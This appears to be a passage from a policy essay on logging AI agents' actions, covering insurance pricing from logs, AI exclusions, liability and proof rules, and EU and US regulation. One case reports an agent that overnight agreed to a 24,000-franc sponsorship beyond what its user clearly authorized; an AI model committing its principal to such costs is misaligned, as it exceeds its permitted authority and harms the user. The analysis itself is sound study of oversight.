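A program first sorts each logged action into a class, such as reading, writing, moving money or deleting. It then scores the action on five features: how hard it is to undo, how much it could affect, how uncertain it is, how late in the task it comes, and how clearly an investigator could attribute a loss to it. The first score multiplies the others, so an action that changes nothing adds no risk. The program combines the average action score with the worst ones, uses the result to estimate the chance and size of a loss, and calculates the expected claim:

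*L = p · v · (1 − ρ) · E[min(max(S − D, 0), C)]*

Here *p* is the chance of a loss, *v* is the attribution score and *ρ* is the share the customer keeps. *S* is the size of the loss, *D* the deductible the customer pays first, and *C* the most the insurer pays. Suppose there is a 2% chance of a loss of 1 million, *v* is 0.8, the customer keeps 10%, the deductible is 100,000 and the limit is 500,000. The expected claim is 0.02 × 0.8 × 0.9 × 500,000, or 7,200. A higher *v* raises the expected claim, so better evidence can raise the premium here too.

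The premium adds a charge for very bad outcomes:

*P = (1 + θ)E[L] + λCVaR₉₅(L)*

Here *θ* is the insurer's markup, CVaR₉₅ is the average loss in the worst 5% of cases, and *λ* is how heavily the insurer charges for those cases. This charge could make the discount for records much larger than 44,000. In the base example, the average loss in the worst 5% of years is 2.8 million without records and 1.92 million with them. With no markup and a *λ* of 0.12, the discount would be about 150,000, enough to pay for the records. But insurance without records would then cost 476,000 a year for an expected loss of 140,000, and many firms would probably go uninsured. Xu and colleagues found a similar trade-off in their simulations, where a heavier charge for bad outcomes made the insurer more likely to have enough money to pay its claims but reduced the number of buyers.

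In a test on 25,000 simulated tasks, charging every customer of a product the same price missed the expected loss by an average of $17,700 per task, while pricing from logs missed it by $569. However, the losses in the test came from the same kind of rules as the prices, which explains much of that accuracy.

Another test used 1,000 real logs of coding agents from the SWE-smith dataset, with invented customers and financial stakes added. More accurate pricing alone did not reduce the worst losses, which fell by 72% only when the risk score also triggered a check before a dangerous action. In a separate test on 5,000 coding logs, the score ranked a failed run as riskier than a successful one about 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

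Xu and colleagues do not report that any insurer uses the method, and they say there are no histories of settled agent claims yet to calibrate it. They limit the method to agents with a defined type of task and restricted permissions, because there is no comparable history for the logs of an agent that can do anything.

### Who gains by proving that it is safe

A safe firm can use records to avoid subsidizing risky ones. In a simulation by Xu and colleagues, when all customers were charged the same price, low-risk customers overpaid by $17,000 to $20,000 per task and left the market.

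Suppose half the firms like the one in the base example have a 1% yearly chance of an incident and half have a 3% chance, and an insurer can tell them apart only from their records. If no firm keeps records, every firm pays a premium of 140,000. If all the lower-risk firms keep records, the insurer knows that a firm without them is higher-risk and charges it 210,000.

| Firm | Yearly saving on premiums from recording, if no other firm records | Saving if all the other safe firms record | Value of its records to society |
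| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Safe (1%) | 92,000 | 162,000 | 90,000 |
| Risky (3%) | −4,000 | 66,000 | 270,000 |

When recording costs 150,000, there are two stable outcomes, one in which no firm keeps records and one in which only the safe firms do. In the second, the safe firms spend 150,000 on records worth only 90,000 to society, mainly to show that they are safe, while the risky firms go without records that would be worth 270,000. Basing premiums on records can therefore increase recording without directing it to the agents where it matters most.

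### Silent coverage and new exclusions

Trout and colleagues report that, as of March 2026, more than 90% of insurers' exposure to agents came from policies whose wording neither included nor excluded the risk, which is known as silent coverage. Nearly half of the underwriters surveyed at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, thought their customers managed AI risk adequately. In a separate survey of businesses, only one in five reported a mature system for governing autonomous agents.

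An insurer that hasn't asked about agents can't reward a firm for recording what they do. Under silent coverage of the whole loss, the firm in the base example would gain nothing from its records. If the policy excludes the loss, the firm bears it, and its gain from recording returns to 44,000, provided the firm knows about the exclusion and has enough assets to pay.

Insurers are quickly adding AI exclusions. In January 2026, the Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies. One of these forms, CG4047, removes cover for injury and damage "arising out of" any system that learns from data and can create content or responses (Lyons, 2026, *Arising Out of AI?*). That definition includes both a chatbot that only drafts text and an agent that sends money.

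According to CSIS, state regulators had approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI by April, and more than 60 insurers filed for such exclusions during the year. In August, *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026) reported 2,369 records of generative AI exclusions in force. Firms may not have noticed these exclusions, according to Erin Kenneally, whose company sells evidence about AI risk to underwriters (Hinton, 2026, *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don't Know They've Lost Cover*).

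AI exclusions also give some firms a reason to prefer poor records. An insurer normally has to prove that an exclusion applies. If a firm's logs can't distinguish its agent's actions from its employees', as the Cloud Security Alliance found at many organizations, the insurer may be unable to show that AI was involved. A clear log could provide that proof, and the firm could lose its cover.

Trout and colleagues describe a narrower exclusion, for losses that originate in the model. Insurers want it because three companies supply the models for more than 80% of business deployments, so one faulty model could cause losses at thousands of insured firms at once. But they can hardly enforce it without logs. To show that a false statement came from the model and not from the customer's own software, an investigator might have to rerun the same request on the model alone and check the instructions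 and data that the customer had added. Insurers therefore have a reason to pay for logs that make these checks possible, but a customer that pays for them may be paying for evidence that defeats its own claim.

### Whether today's agent policies require logs

A few insurers now cover AI explicitly. CSIS reports that CFC added this cover to seven product lines in June 2026, that Munich Re insures the performance of a mortgage-screening tool it has evaluated, and that Beazley's underwriters ask structured questions about AI governance. The largest limits are $25 million to $50 million per customer, which would be more than enough for the base example but not for the biggest deployments.

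None of those descriptions mentions a duty to keep logs. The clearest requirement is in AIUC-1, the standard that AIUC maintains. Fortune (2025) describes AIUC's plan to test agents against the standard and offer better insurance terms for those that pass. ElevenLabs, which makes AI voice agents, announced insurance tied to its certification and said it automatically monitors all calls.

The standard, as copied at myctrl.tools, requires logging where the law permits it and sets a 12-month interval for the requirement. The log should help investigators explain what the system did, for example by recording inputs, processing steps, outputs and metadata. A company can typically use a screenshot of its logging settings or some sample entries to show that it complies. A screenshot shows that logging was on at the time, but it can't guarantee that the log will contain the approval behind a particular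 email eight months later.

Other insurers may be moving the same way. According to Adversa AI, a security company, the insurer QBE's guidance on stolen access to AI models recommends logging every call to a model and the user responsible. Adversa AI expects underwriters to ask for documented proof of such controls, though it benefits from that expectation. Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026) reports that Harbor, a start-up that raised $10 million in October, plans to monitor every agent a client runs, block bad actions and insure the remaining risk. An insurer that did this wouldn't have to rely on a client's description of its records.

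### Forensic reports and pooled incident data

Trout and colleagues recommend that insurers encourage or require a structured forensic report before they settle a major claim. Schwarcz and colleagues found that lawyers tend to discourage written reports, and this recommendation would counter that habit.

But an insurer that pays the firm's damages has the same reason as the lawyer to avoid creating evidence, and Trout and colleagues acknowledge that insurers have sometimes helped clients hide damaging information. An insurer with many similar clients does, however, gain from benefits to all of them, which a single firm would ignore. In the earlier example, a report was worthwhile for the firm only if it lowered the chance of a repeat by about 19 percentage points. If one insurer covers ten firms running the same agent and shares the lesson with all of them, the report is worthwhile for the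 insurer if it lowers each firm's chance of an incident by just under 2 points. The insurer still does not gain from preventing incidents at its competitors' clients or harm to victims who would not be compensated.

They also want insurers to pool data on incidents and near misses, including estimated losses, root causes, tool logs and redacted transcripts. Their model is the Closed Claims Project, which used insurers' malpractice claims to find safer ways to give anesthesia. They credit it with helping to reduce deaths and premiums.

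Insurers have been slow to share claims data because they hope it will help them set better prices than their competitors. Major cyber insurers formed a data-sharing partnership only in 2021. Trout and colleagues argue that data on AI agents will lose its competitive value faster, because the technology changes within months, and that much of it is less sensitive than data about security breaches. This is plausible, but a young company like AIUC, with few claims of its own, has more to gain from pooling than a large insurer does. Trout and colleagues also expect voluntary reporting to leave out embarrassing near misses, and think governments will have to require some disclosure.

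### Evidence from cyber and car insurance

Trout and colleagues report that cyber insurers routinely offer discounts of up to 25% for excellent security, and that nuclear insurers have varied premiums by up to about 40% based on engineering inspections. On the base firm's premium of 140,000, these reductions would save 35,000 and 56,000, both far below the cost of full records.

Researchers agree less on whether cyber insurers make their clients safer. Woods and Moore (2020), in *Does Insurance Have a Future in Governing Cybersecurity?*, identified features of the market that limit insurers' influence on security. Trout and colleagues acknowledge that scholars are generally skeptical, but argue that some insurers do reduce losses. They point to the loss ratio, the share of premiums that an insurer pays out in claims. Between 2019 and 2020, as ransomware attacks surged, the gap in loss ratios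 between the best and worst quartiles of large American cyber insurers widened from 53 to 74 percentage points. They also cite a German survey in which losses at insured businesses rose by about 70% over four years, compared with 250% across the economy.

Neither comparison isolates the effect of insurance. An insurer can have a low loss ratio because it chose safer clients or charged them more, and Trout and colleagues attribute only part of the gap to better security. Firms that buy cyber insurance may also be more careful to begin with. A stronger test would compare similar firms before and after an insurer imposed a particular requirement.

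Insurers can also act late. Trout and colleagues argue that if cyber insurers had agreed on minimum requirements earlier, they could have spread protections such as two-factor login sooner and reduced ransomware losses in 2020 and 2021. An insurer sees more incidents than any one client, but competition can stop it from acting on what it knows.

Cyber insurers have since moved from yearly questionnaires, which clients often answer incorrectly, to automatic scans of their systems. An outside scan can find an exposed server but can't show whether a firm keeps records of approvals. For agents, Trout and colleagues suggest that model providers and cloud companies should give insurers data on clients' tool calls and on whether human approval steps are working. This could make checking cheap, though only for the parts of the record that those companies hold.

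Car insurance provides better evidence on monitoring. Jin and Vasserman (2021), in *Buying Data from Consumers*, studied a large American insurer that offered drivers possible discounts if they temporarily accepted a tracking device. Safer drivers were more likely to accept, and those who did became about 30% safer while monitored. With agents, monitoring should be more likely to reveal which are safe than to make them safer, since a log reduces risk only if someone acts on it.

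Many drivers turned down the offer even though they could have saved money, so the insurer had to give large discounts to attract them. Companies may be at least as reluctant, since their logs contain customers' data and possible evidence of their own mistakes.

Jin and Vasserman also estimated that forcing the insurer to make its monitoring data public would reduce its incentive to collect the data, which would lead to less monitoring and leave consumers worse off. This complicates the case for pooling. Sharing anonymous reports of past incidents would probably reduce that incentive less than sharing each client's live monitoring data, because an insurer uses the live data to identify and keep its safest customers.

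### When an insurer's copy becomes evidence

A firm may worry that someone suing it will demand the records it gave its insurer. For ordinary logs, sharing may add little risk, because an opponent in an American lawsuit can generally demand relevant logs from the firm itself. The main difference is that once the insurer has a copy, the firm can no longer remove the evidence by deleting its own. This helps a victim, but it gives a nervous firm a reason to refuse the discount.

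The risk is greater for documents that exist only because the insurer asked for them, such as test results, lists of weaknesses and reports of near misses. If a quarterly test shows that the approval step often fails and the firm doesn't fix it, the test could later help prove that the firm knew about the danger. Sharing a lawyer's forensic report with an insurer might also weaken the claim that the report is confidential, as wide distribution did in the Capital One case. American courts differ in how they treat communications with insurers.

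Underwriters could reduce the problem by asking clients for less information. Trout and colleagues suggest rewarding clients that share summary scores from their tests, which would reveal less than complete transcripts. They also want governments to adjust liability and court disclosure rules so that firms have less reason to hide or destroy incident data.

The insurer may use the records against its client. If a firm says it logs every approval and an investigation finds that it doesn't, the insurer may dispute the firm's insurance claim. This threat gives insured firms a reason to keep the records they promised, though cautious firms also have a reason to promise as little as possible.

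## Liability rules and rules of evidence

Insurers count harm to outsiders only where the law makes their clients pay for it. How much a firm pays depends on the liability rule and on what courts do when nobody can show what an agent did.

### Four rules applied to the base example

The table shows what an incident would cost the firm in the base example under four rules. As before, the chance of an incident is 2% a year and full records cost 150,000 a year.

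| Rule | Cost of an incident without records | Cost with records | Yearly gain from recording |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Victims must prove their case, and records help them do it | 7m | 4.8m | 44,000 |
| The firm always pays in full | 15m | 6m | 180,000 |
| Missing records raise the chance of liability to 90% | 14m | 4.8m | 184,000 |
| The firm always pays in full, but has only 6m to lose | 6m | 6m | 0 |

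When victims have to prove their case, the firm keeps no records, partly because records would help victims win. If the firm always pays for the full harm, it keeps records, because it saves the whole 9 million by which they reduce the harm and so gains as much as society does.

The 90% figure represents an adverse presumption, a rule that lets a court assume the worst about a party that cannot or will not produce its records. Under this rule, a firm without records expects to pay 9 million of the outsiders' 10 million loss, leaving 1 million uncompensated, while a firm with records expects to pay 2.8 million of 4 million, leaving 1.2 million. Because of that 0.2 million difference per incident, the firm gains 4,000 a year more than society does. A weaker presumption would also work, since the firm would start recording once missing records raised the chance of liability to 73%.

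These figures assume that the firm's own agent caused the harm. A court often will not know whether the fault lay with the deployer, the model or an outside tool, and will hold the deployer liable only if the deployer more likely than not caused the harm. *Uncertainty Over Causation and the Determination of Civil Liability* (Shavell, 1985) shows that this threshold can distort behavior because some parties may face too little liability.

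Suppose the deployer causes 40% of incidents of a certain kind, and without records every case looks the same. The court always puts the probability that the deployer caused the incident at 40%, so the deployer never pays. With records, it pays the outsiders' 4 million in the 40% of cases it caused, so recording is worth only 28,000 a year to the deployer. If the court instead awarded damages in proportion to the probability, the deployer would pay 4 million per incident without records, and would gain 108,000 a year from recording. The other 72,000 of society's gain would go to the firms liable for the remaining 60% of cases, which might be willing to help pay for the records.

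### When record-keeping counts as due care

Under negligence, a firm's gain from recording depends partly on what courts count as care. Suppose a court looks only at precautions such as approval steps and permissions, and can tell from evidence other than records that the firm took them. The firm then pays outsiders nothing whether or not it keeps records, so it gains only the 60,000 a year that records save on its own losses. If the firm needs records to prove its care, the gain rises to 100,000, as in the earlier example of the careful firm, but that is still less than the cost of recording.

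If a court treats missing records as negligence in itself, an incident costs the firm 15 million without records and 2 million with them. Recording is then worth 260,000 a year to the firm. This is more than society gains, because a firm with records pays nothing towards the 4 million that outsiders still lose.

Usually, though, a victim must show that the lack of care caused the harm. Missing records mainly make the harm larger, so the firm could argue that outsiders would have lost 4 million anyway. If the court accepts this and awards only the other 6 million, recording is worth exactly 180,000 to the firm, the same as its value to society. But proving how much of the harm better records would have prevented may itself require records.

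If courts count record-keeping as part of the care a firm owes, they also need to know when it is worthwhile. At a 1.5% yearly chance of an incident, records are worth 135,000 to society, which is less than they cost. If a court required them from every firm and awarded full damages, they would be worth 195,000 to a firm at that risk, and the firm would buy them anyway.

*Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) proposes that courts use an AI system's safety architecture as a proxy for the standard of care. Logging could be part of that architecture, but a court would still have to decide which fields a careful firm should have recorded.

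Negligence also fails to discourage firms from running too many risky agents. In the base example, a firm that keeps records and escapes liability still imposes expected losses of 80,000 a year on outsiders. It would deploy an agent that earned it 50,000 a year after its other costs, even though society would be better off without that agent.

Arlen and Kraakman therefore combine the two kinds of liability. They separate preventive measures, which make wrongdoing harder, from policing measures, which raise the chance that the authorities will discover and punish it. Strict liability generally works better for preventive measures, because the firm knows better than a court which ones are worthwhile. Duties work better for policing measures, because strict liability can penalize a firm for discovering its own offences. An approval step is mainly preventive, while a log is closer to policing.

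Under the combined rule they favor, penalties are high but fall for firms that monitor, investigate and report. Firms that meet all these duties still pay a penalty equal to the harm divided by the probability of detection, so they bear the cost of running a risky business. The reporting duty would matter for AI agents because a firm could otherwise qualify for the lower penalty by keeping logs it never read.

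In the base example, this means multiplying damages by five for a firm without records and by about 1.4 for a firm with them. As calculated earlier, this makes recording worth 180,000 a year. But a firm without records would then owe 50 million, and a penalty that large has its full effect only if the firm can pay it. An adverse presumption gives nearly the same incentive and never costs the firm more than 15 million per incident, because it makes payment more likely rather than larger.

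### Firms with too little to lose

A firm is judgment-proof if it has too few assets to pay the damages it could owe. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, points out that an injurer with $30,000 in assets treats a liability of $100,000 like one of $30,000. Such a firm takes too little care and may also take on activities it should avoid.

The firm with 6 million to lose is an extreme case because an incident takes everything it has, with or without records. Without records, the incident costs the firm 5 million directly, and victims owed 10 million can collect only the remaining 1 million. With records, the firm loses 2 million directly and pays victims the full 4 million they are owed. The victims' uncompensated loss falls from 9 million to zero, so they receive the whole social gain from the records.

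Shavell's model gives a milder result here because care lowers the chance of an accident rather than its size. Halving the chance of an incident would save the same firm 60,000 a year, compared with 150,000 for society. The firm would still have some reason to prevent incidents, but none to make them less costly. If the law always makes a firm pay in full, a firm in the base example needs about 13.5 million to lose before recording is worth 150,000 a year to it.

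The other rules give the firm with 6 million slightly more reason to record.

| Rule | Yearly gain for a firm that can always pay | Yearly gain for a firm with 6m to lose |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Victims must prove their case, and records help them | 44,000 | 8,000 |
| The firm always pays in full | 180,000 | 0 |
| Missing records raise the chance of liability to 90% | 184,000 | 22,000 |
| Negligence, if a firm without records counts as careless | 260,000 | 80,000 |

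A poorer firm gains most from keeping records when they give it a chance of paying nothing. Shavell finds the same for care in general. A careful injurer can escape payment under negligence but can only lower its chance of having to pay under strict liability. A lack of assets therefore does less to weaken the incentive for care under negligence.

This ranking depends on the assumption that care takes effort rather than money. According to *On the Judgment Proof Problem*, strict liability induces more care than negligence when care costs money. Money spent on care is no longer available for victims to collect. In the base example, a firm that would lose everything in an incident saves 2% of the 150,000 it spends on records, or 3,000 a year, which is too little to change the ranking.

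In *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan distinguish the judgment-proof firm, which cannot pay, from the "disappearing defendant", whom nobody catches. The distinction matters when choosing a remedy because higher damages or a presumption can offset a low chance of being held liable, but they do little when the firm cannot pay.

Compulsory insurance could help. If the law required the firm to insure against all claims by outsiders, and victims could always establish liability, the premium would be 200,000 a year without records and 80,000 with them. Records would also save the firm 60,000 on its own losses, so it would gain the full 180,000 from keeping them. But if the insurer couldn't see whether the firm kept records, the firm would gain only 60,000. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, likewise concludes that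 compulsory cover improves incentives where insurers can observe care and weakens them where they cannot. A firm with 6 million has little reason to buy such cover voluntarily, since much of the premium would pay for losses that its victims would otherwise bear.

The law could instead require every deployer to have a minimum level of assets. Shavell warns that this can shut out firms that ought to take part. A minimum of 13.5 million would exclude a start-up that, with records in place, would be expected to cause 80,000 a year of harm and could easily afford to pay for it. Courts could also make a parent company or business partner liable, which works best if that company has money at stake and some control over the agent.

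### Who has to produce the evidence

The party with the burden of proof on a question loses if nobody produces evidence about it. Hay and Spier (1997), in *Burdens of Proof in Civil Litigation*, argue that courts can use the burden to keep litigation cheap. In their model, both sides know what the evidence shows, and the side with the burden presents it only if it is favorable. The victim should therefore carry the burden if

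*(chance of wrongdoing) × (victim's cost of proving it) < (chance of no wrongdoing) × (defendant's cost of proving that)*

Who should carry the burden of proof depends partly on what the court already knows. In one of Hay and Spier's examples, defendants usually obey the law 90% of the time and proof costs the victim 50% more than the defendant. The victim should carry the burden unless the known facts are at least six times as likely after wrongdoing as after proper conduct. But if proof cost the victim more than nine times as much as the defendant, the defendant should carry the burden even if the known facts favored neither side. A stranger trying to reconstruct what a company's agent did could easily face costs that high. The victim can demand the company's files, but sifting through them is part of the cost of proof.

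Courts already make exceptions on these grounds. When goods are damaged while someone is storing them for the owner, courts may presume that the keeper was careless, because the keeper has better access to the evidence. Customer data in the care of a company's agent is a similar case.

Hay and Spier also show that if a court knows a defendant could cheaply prove its care with reliable evidence, and the defendant doesn't, the court can infer carelessness however high the standard of proof. The inference fails if the evidence never existed, because a firm that was careful but kept no records can't prove its care either.

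In their model, moving the burden of proof doesn't change how much care a defendant takes, so long as the standard of care is efficient and evidence is cheap compared with the harm. This result fails when records are missing. Suppose an agent has a 2% chance each year of causing outsiders 15 million of harm, and an approval step costing 100,000 a year would halve that chance. If there are no records and the victims have the burden, they can prove nothing, so the firm skips the step. If the firm has the burden, it cannot prove its care and pays for every incident, as under strict liability. It then takes the step, because doing so reduces its expected damages from 300,000 to 150,000 a year. It would also pay up to 150,000 a year for records that could prove it had taken the step.

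Sanchirico (2008), in *A Primary Activity Approach to Proof Burdens*, finds that a dispute about one party's conduct has the greatest effect on that conduct when the other party carries the burden of proof. In an incident involving an AI agent, the other party would be the victim, so the finding seems to weigh against placing the burden on the firm. But a victim can carry the burden only with some evidence, and the firm may have been the only party able to create it.

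Firms also have to know about a presumption in advance for it to affect what they record. *Rules of Proof, Courts, and Incentives* (2007) finds that when parties can distort imperfect evidence about care, ordinary rules of proof can lead to efficient or inefficient outcomes. Telling courts which party has the burden of proof helps everyone coordinate on an efficient outcome.

*Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) proposes that whoever controls an agent's logging should have to keep tamper-evident records of prompts, tool calls, approvals and permissions. If logs were missing or selectively designed, courts could treat that as evidence of a defective design, and could presume that the missing evidence was unfavorable to that party or shift the burden of proof.

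One of Yao's cases shows why the approval record matters. In early 2026, a man asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot or meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos. Overnight, the agent agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs. Whether he should pay depends partly on what he authorized and whether the software gave him a chance to approve the deal. If the developer's system never recorded approvals, the missing record would count against the developer rather than the user under Yao's proposal.

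### Records destroyed and records never made

Most current rules deal better with records that a party destroyed or withheld than with records that it never made.

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must write into national law by 9 December 2026, goes furthest towards covering both. It applies to products placed on the market after that date and treats software, including AI, as a product. An agent's developer can therefore be liable for a defect without being at fault. Under Article 9, a claimant with a plausible case can have the court order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence "at its disposal". If the defendant fails to do so, the court must presume under Article 10 that the product was defective. This presumption doesn't cover logs that were never made, because they aren't at the defendant's disposal.

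Two other presumptions in Article 10 can help claimants when records are missing. A court must presume a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of damage that occurred. According to the Directive's recitals, which explain its purpose, this includes products that lack legally required means of logging. A court must also presume a defect, a causal link or both if technical complexity makes them excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that they are likely. That could help a victim whose case would otherwise fail for lack of a record that no law required. Defendants can rebut all of these presumptions.

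The Directive's rules of evidence apply only to a limited range of harms and defendants. Individuals can claim compensation for death, injury, damage to property and the loss or corruption of personal-use data. Financial loss or a breach of privacy is not enough by itself, so the customer whose details went to a stranger would probably have no claim under the Directive. Liability falls mainly on manufacturers, including software developers. A firm that only uses an agent is normally not covered unless it has substantially modified the product.

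The AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in 2022, would have filled part of that gap. It covered claims based on fault, including claims against deployers. Courts could have presumed carelessness when a defendant ignored an order to disclose or preserve evidence about a high-risk system. In some cases, they could also have presumed that the fault had caused the AI's output. The directive's disclosure rule also concerned evidence that the defendant already had. The official notice of its withdrawal is dated 6 October 2025, according to Sardianos and colleagues. Claims against deployers now depend mainly on each country's own rules.

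In American federal courts, Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure governs lost electronic evidence. It applies if a party should have preserved the information for a lawsuit, lost it by failing to take reasonable steps, and cannot restore or replace it. If the loss harms the other side's case, the court may order measures to remedy that harm. The court may tell the jury to assume the lost evidence was unfavorable to the party that lost it, or decide the case against that party, only if the party meant to deprive its opponent of the evidence, and gross negligence does not meet that standard.

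The duty to preserve begins when a party can reasonably anticipate a lawsuit. If a firm routinely deletes its logs after 30 days and first hears of the misdirected email on day 40, it has usually broken no duty. If its staff noticed the mistake on day 2 and expected a claim, they should have stopped the deletion. The rule imposes no general duty to create records, so the sanctions apply only to firms that recorded something. For the firm in the base example, the gain from starting to record therefore stays at 44,000, or slightly less if there is some risk of sanctions.

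A victim can still argue that a careful company would have kept a log, but that argument concerns negligence, not lost evidence. Yao reports that a 2025 California law, AB 316, removes one possible reply by preventing defendants that developed, modified or used an AI system from relying on its autonomy as a standalone defense. The victim must still prove the rest of the case.

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in Congress, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). Even if no rule required records, a developer that had to pay for the harm would want records that limited it. But a victim might still need evidence that the model took the action and that nobody intended it, and much of that evidence would be in the deployer's logs. If the developer paid in place of the deployer,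 the deployer in the base example would gain only 60,000 from recording, so the developer would have to require records in its contracts or pay for them.

### Objections to assuming the worst

An adverse presumption may be hard on small firms. Some of the cost of good records is fixed, so a company whose losses are a tenth of those in the base example might still have to spend much of the 150,000. Under the 90% presumption, full records would be worth to such a company only 18,400 a year. It would probably go without them and pay more damages, while larger competitors could spread the cost over more business.

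Part of that extra payment is deserved because it compensates people the firm's agent actually harmed. The objection is stronger where the firm was careful and would have owed nothing under negligence. Courts could reduce the problem by presuming the worst only about facts that a firm of that size could have recorded cheaply, such as approvals and the agent's identity. Hay and Spier's reasoning supports this limit, because the case for shifting the burden of proof weakens as the defendant's cost of producing evidence rises. Yao's version would also spare a small deployer whose vendor controlled the logging.

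Firms might also respond by storing everything. They would then hold more private data, and victims would have to search more files and might still not find a record of the relevant approval. To avoid this, a court could apply the presumption whenever the disputed fact is unrecorded, even if the firm kept other logs. For example, if the dispute is about approval and no entry records one, the court would presume that nobody approved the action.

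That approach works better if the firm has stated in advance what it will record. In the design by Sardianos and colleagues, the deployer seals and publishes a profile before the agent starts work. The profile lists the channels the system will record, those it is known to miss, and how long the deployer will keep the data. A tribunal can then distinguish evidence that has disappeared from evidence the deployer never planned to collect. But the deployer could promise to record very little, so the profile would need a minimum standard, or courts would have to count unreasonable omissions against the deployer.

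A presumption could also invite weak claims. Hay and Spier note that a defendant with the burden of proof will pay something to avoid the cost of proving its innocence, so a claimant may sue without a good case. If a firm would have to spend 200,000 to reconstruct what its agent did, even a groundless claim could bring a settlement close to that amount. If good records reduced the cost to 20,000, the settlement would be at most 20,000. The presumption therefore attracts weak claims mainly against firms without records, which gives those firms another reason to start recording but is unfair to any that had good reasons not to record.

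Courts can discourage such claims by requiring some evidence before shifting the burden of proof, as the EU directive does by requiring a plausible case before a court orders disclosure. The person who received the misdirected email could meet that requirement by producing the email. Someone harmed by an agent that left no sign of its owner could not, because even a strong presumption can only be applied to an identified defendant.

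## Laws and audits that require records

A court can act only after an agent has harmed someone and the victim has found out whose agent it was. A regulator can demand records and fine a firm that has none, even if nothing has gone wrong. In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), Shavell explains when regulation is likely to work better than the threat of a lawsuit. Regulation has the advantage when firms can't pay for all the harm they might cause, or when victims are unlikely to sue because the harm is hard to trace or spread thinly over many people. Liability has the advantage when firms know more than regulators about their own risks, and it also tends to cost less to run, because courts deal only with cases where harm has occurred, while inspectors must also visit firms that will never have an incident.

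Victims often can't sue because the records are missing, which favors a rule requiring them. But a regulator can't easily tell whether a firm's yearly chance of an incident is 1% or 3%, and in the base example that difference decides whether records are worth having.

### How large the fine must be

The firm in the base example gains 44,000 a year from records that cost 150,000, so a law must make the expected yearly fine for not keeping them exceed the 106,000 difference. If inspectors visit 5% of firms each year, the fine must exceed 2.12 million (106,000 ÷ 0.05), about fourteen times the yearly cost of the records. The firm would owe this fine even if its agent had harmed nobody. The minimum falls to 530,000 if inspectors visit 20% of firms each year, and to 106,000 if they visit all of them.

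A fine can also influence a firm that has too little money to worry about damages. The firm with 6 million to lose gains only 8,000 a year from recording, so the fine must exceed 2.84 million to make recording worthwhile, an amount the firm can afford. An inspector can arrive while the firm is still solvent, whereas damages fall due after an incident has consumed most of its assets.

Inspection costs are unlikely to be the main problem. Society gains 30,000 a year when this firm keeps records, so if inspectors visit once every twenty years on average, each visit could cost up to 600,000 before it cancelled the gain. A bigger problem is that the regulator doesn't know each firm's risk. Under the law, a firm with a 1% chance of an incident would have to spend 150,000 on records worth 90,000 to society, which would leave society worse off.

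### Duties in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act requires logs directly, but only from systems it classes as high-risk. Article 12 requires these systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Developers (Article 19) and deployers (Article 26) must keep the logs they control for at least six months. That is long enough to help a victim who complains 40 days after an incident, when a model provider may already have deleted its copy.

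None of these duties applied in early December 2026. The law firm Cooley reports that amendments to the Act took effect on 27 July. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* timeline, the rules now apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products covered by Annex I. The original deadline for the Annex III uses was August 2026.

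The delay was partly because the technical standards were late. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one harmonised standard for high-risk systems, on quality management. *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) argues that the amendments were mostly cosmetic and only gave Brussels more time. If the base firm were subject to such a law, each year of delay would save it 106,000 and cost society 30,000. A firm that expects another postponement also has less reason to start early.

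Annex III covers uses such as hiring, credit scoring, education and critical infrastructure. An agent that ranks job applicants would normally be covered. One that answers customers' emails normally would not, so its deployer would have no duty under the Act to keep a log, even after 2027.

The Act is also fairly vague about what a log must contain. Article 12 mostly lists purposes, such as helping people notice dangerous situations and monitor the system in use. It names specific fields only for remote biometric identification, such as recognizing faces in a crowd. Those logs must include when each use began and ended, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. The last field is close to the approval field that investigators of an email agent would need, but the Act does not name it for other uses.

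The maximum fine for breaking these duties is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. Large companies face the higher of the two, and small and medium-sized companies the lower. A company with a turnover of €40 million would therefore pay at most €1.2 million. If the yearly chance of inspection were 5%, that fine would be too small to make the firm in the base example keep records.

Under an older law, the General Data Protection Regulation, the deployer in the email case must normally report a personal data breach to the authorities within 72 hours of learning about it, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. The deployer must also document the facts of the breach, its effects and the firm's response. But these duties begin once the firm knows about the breach, when it is too late to record an approval that nobody stored.

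### American rules aimed at the largest developers

Most of the newer American measures cover an even smaller group of companies.

| Measure | Who it covers | Main duty | Status in early December 2026 | Covers an ordinary deployer? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Laws in California, New York and Illinois | Developers of the most powerful models | Report serious incidents | Enacted | No |
| White House accord | Six companies | Internal controls and an outside audit | Voluntary | No |
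| SAFE AI Act | Frontier developers | Report incidents, admit government evaluators | Discussion draft | No |
| MONITOR Act | Frontier developers | Get approval before releasing a model | Bill | No |
| FRONTIER Act | Frontier developers | Undergo independent verification | Revised bill | No |

The state laws combine incident reporting with transparency and safety plans, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). California's SB 53 generally gives a developer 15 days to report a critical safety incident. It defines these incidents in terms of catastrophic risks, deaths and injuries, so an email to the wrong customer would not qualify.

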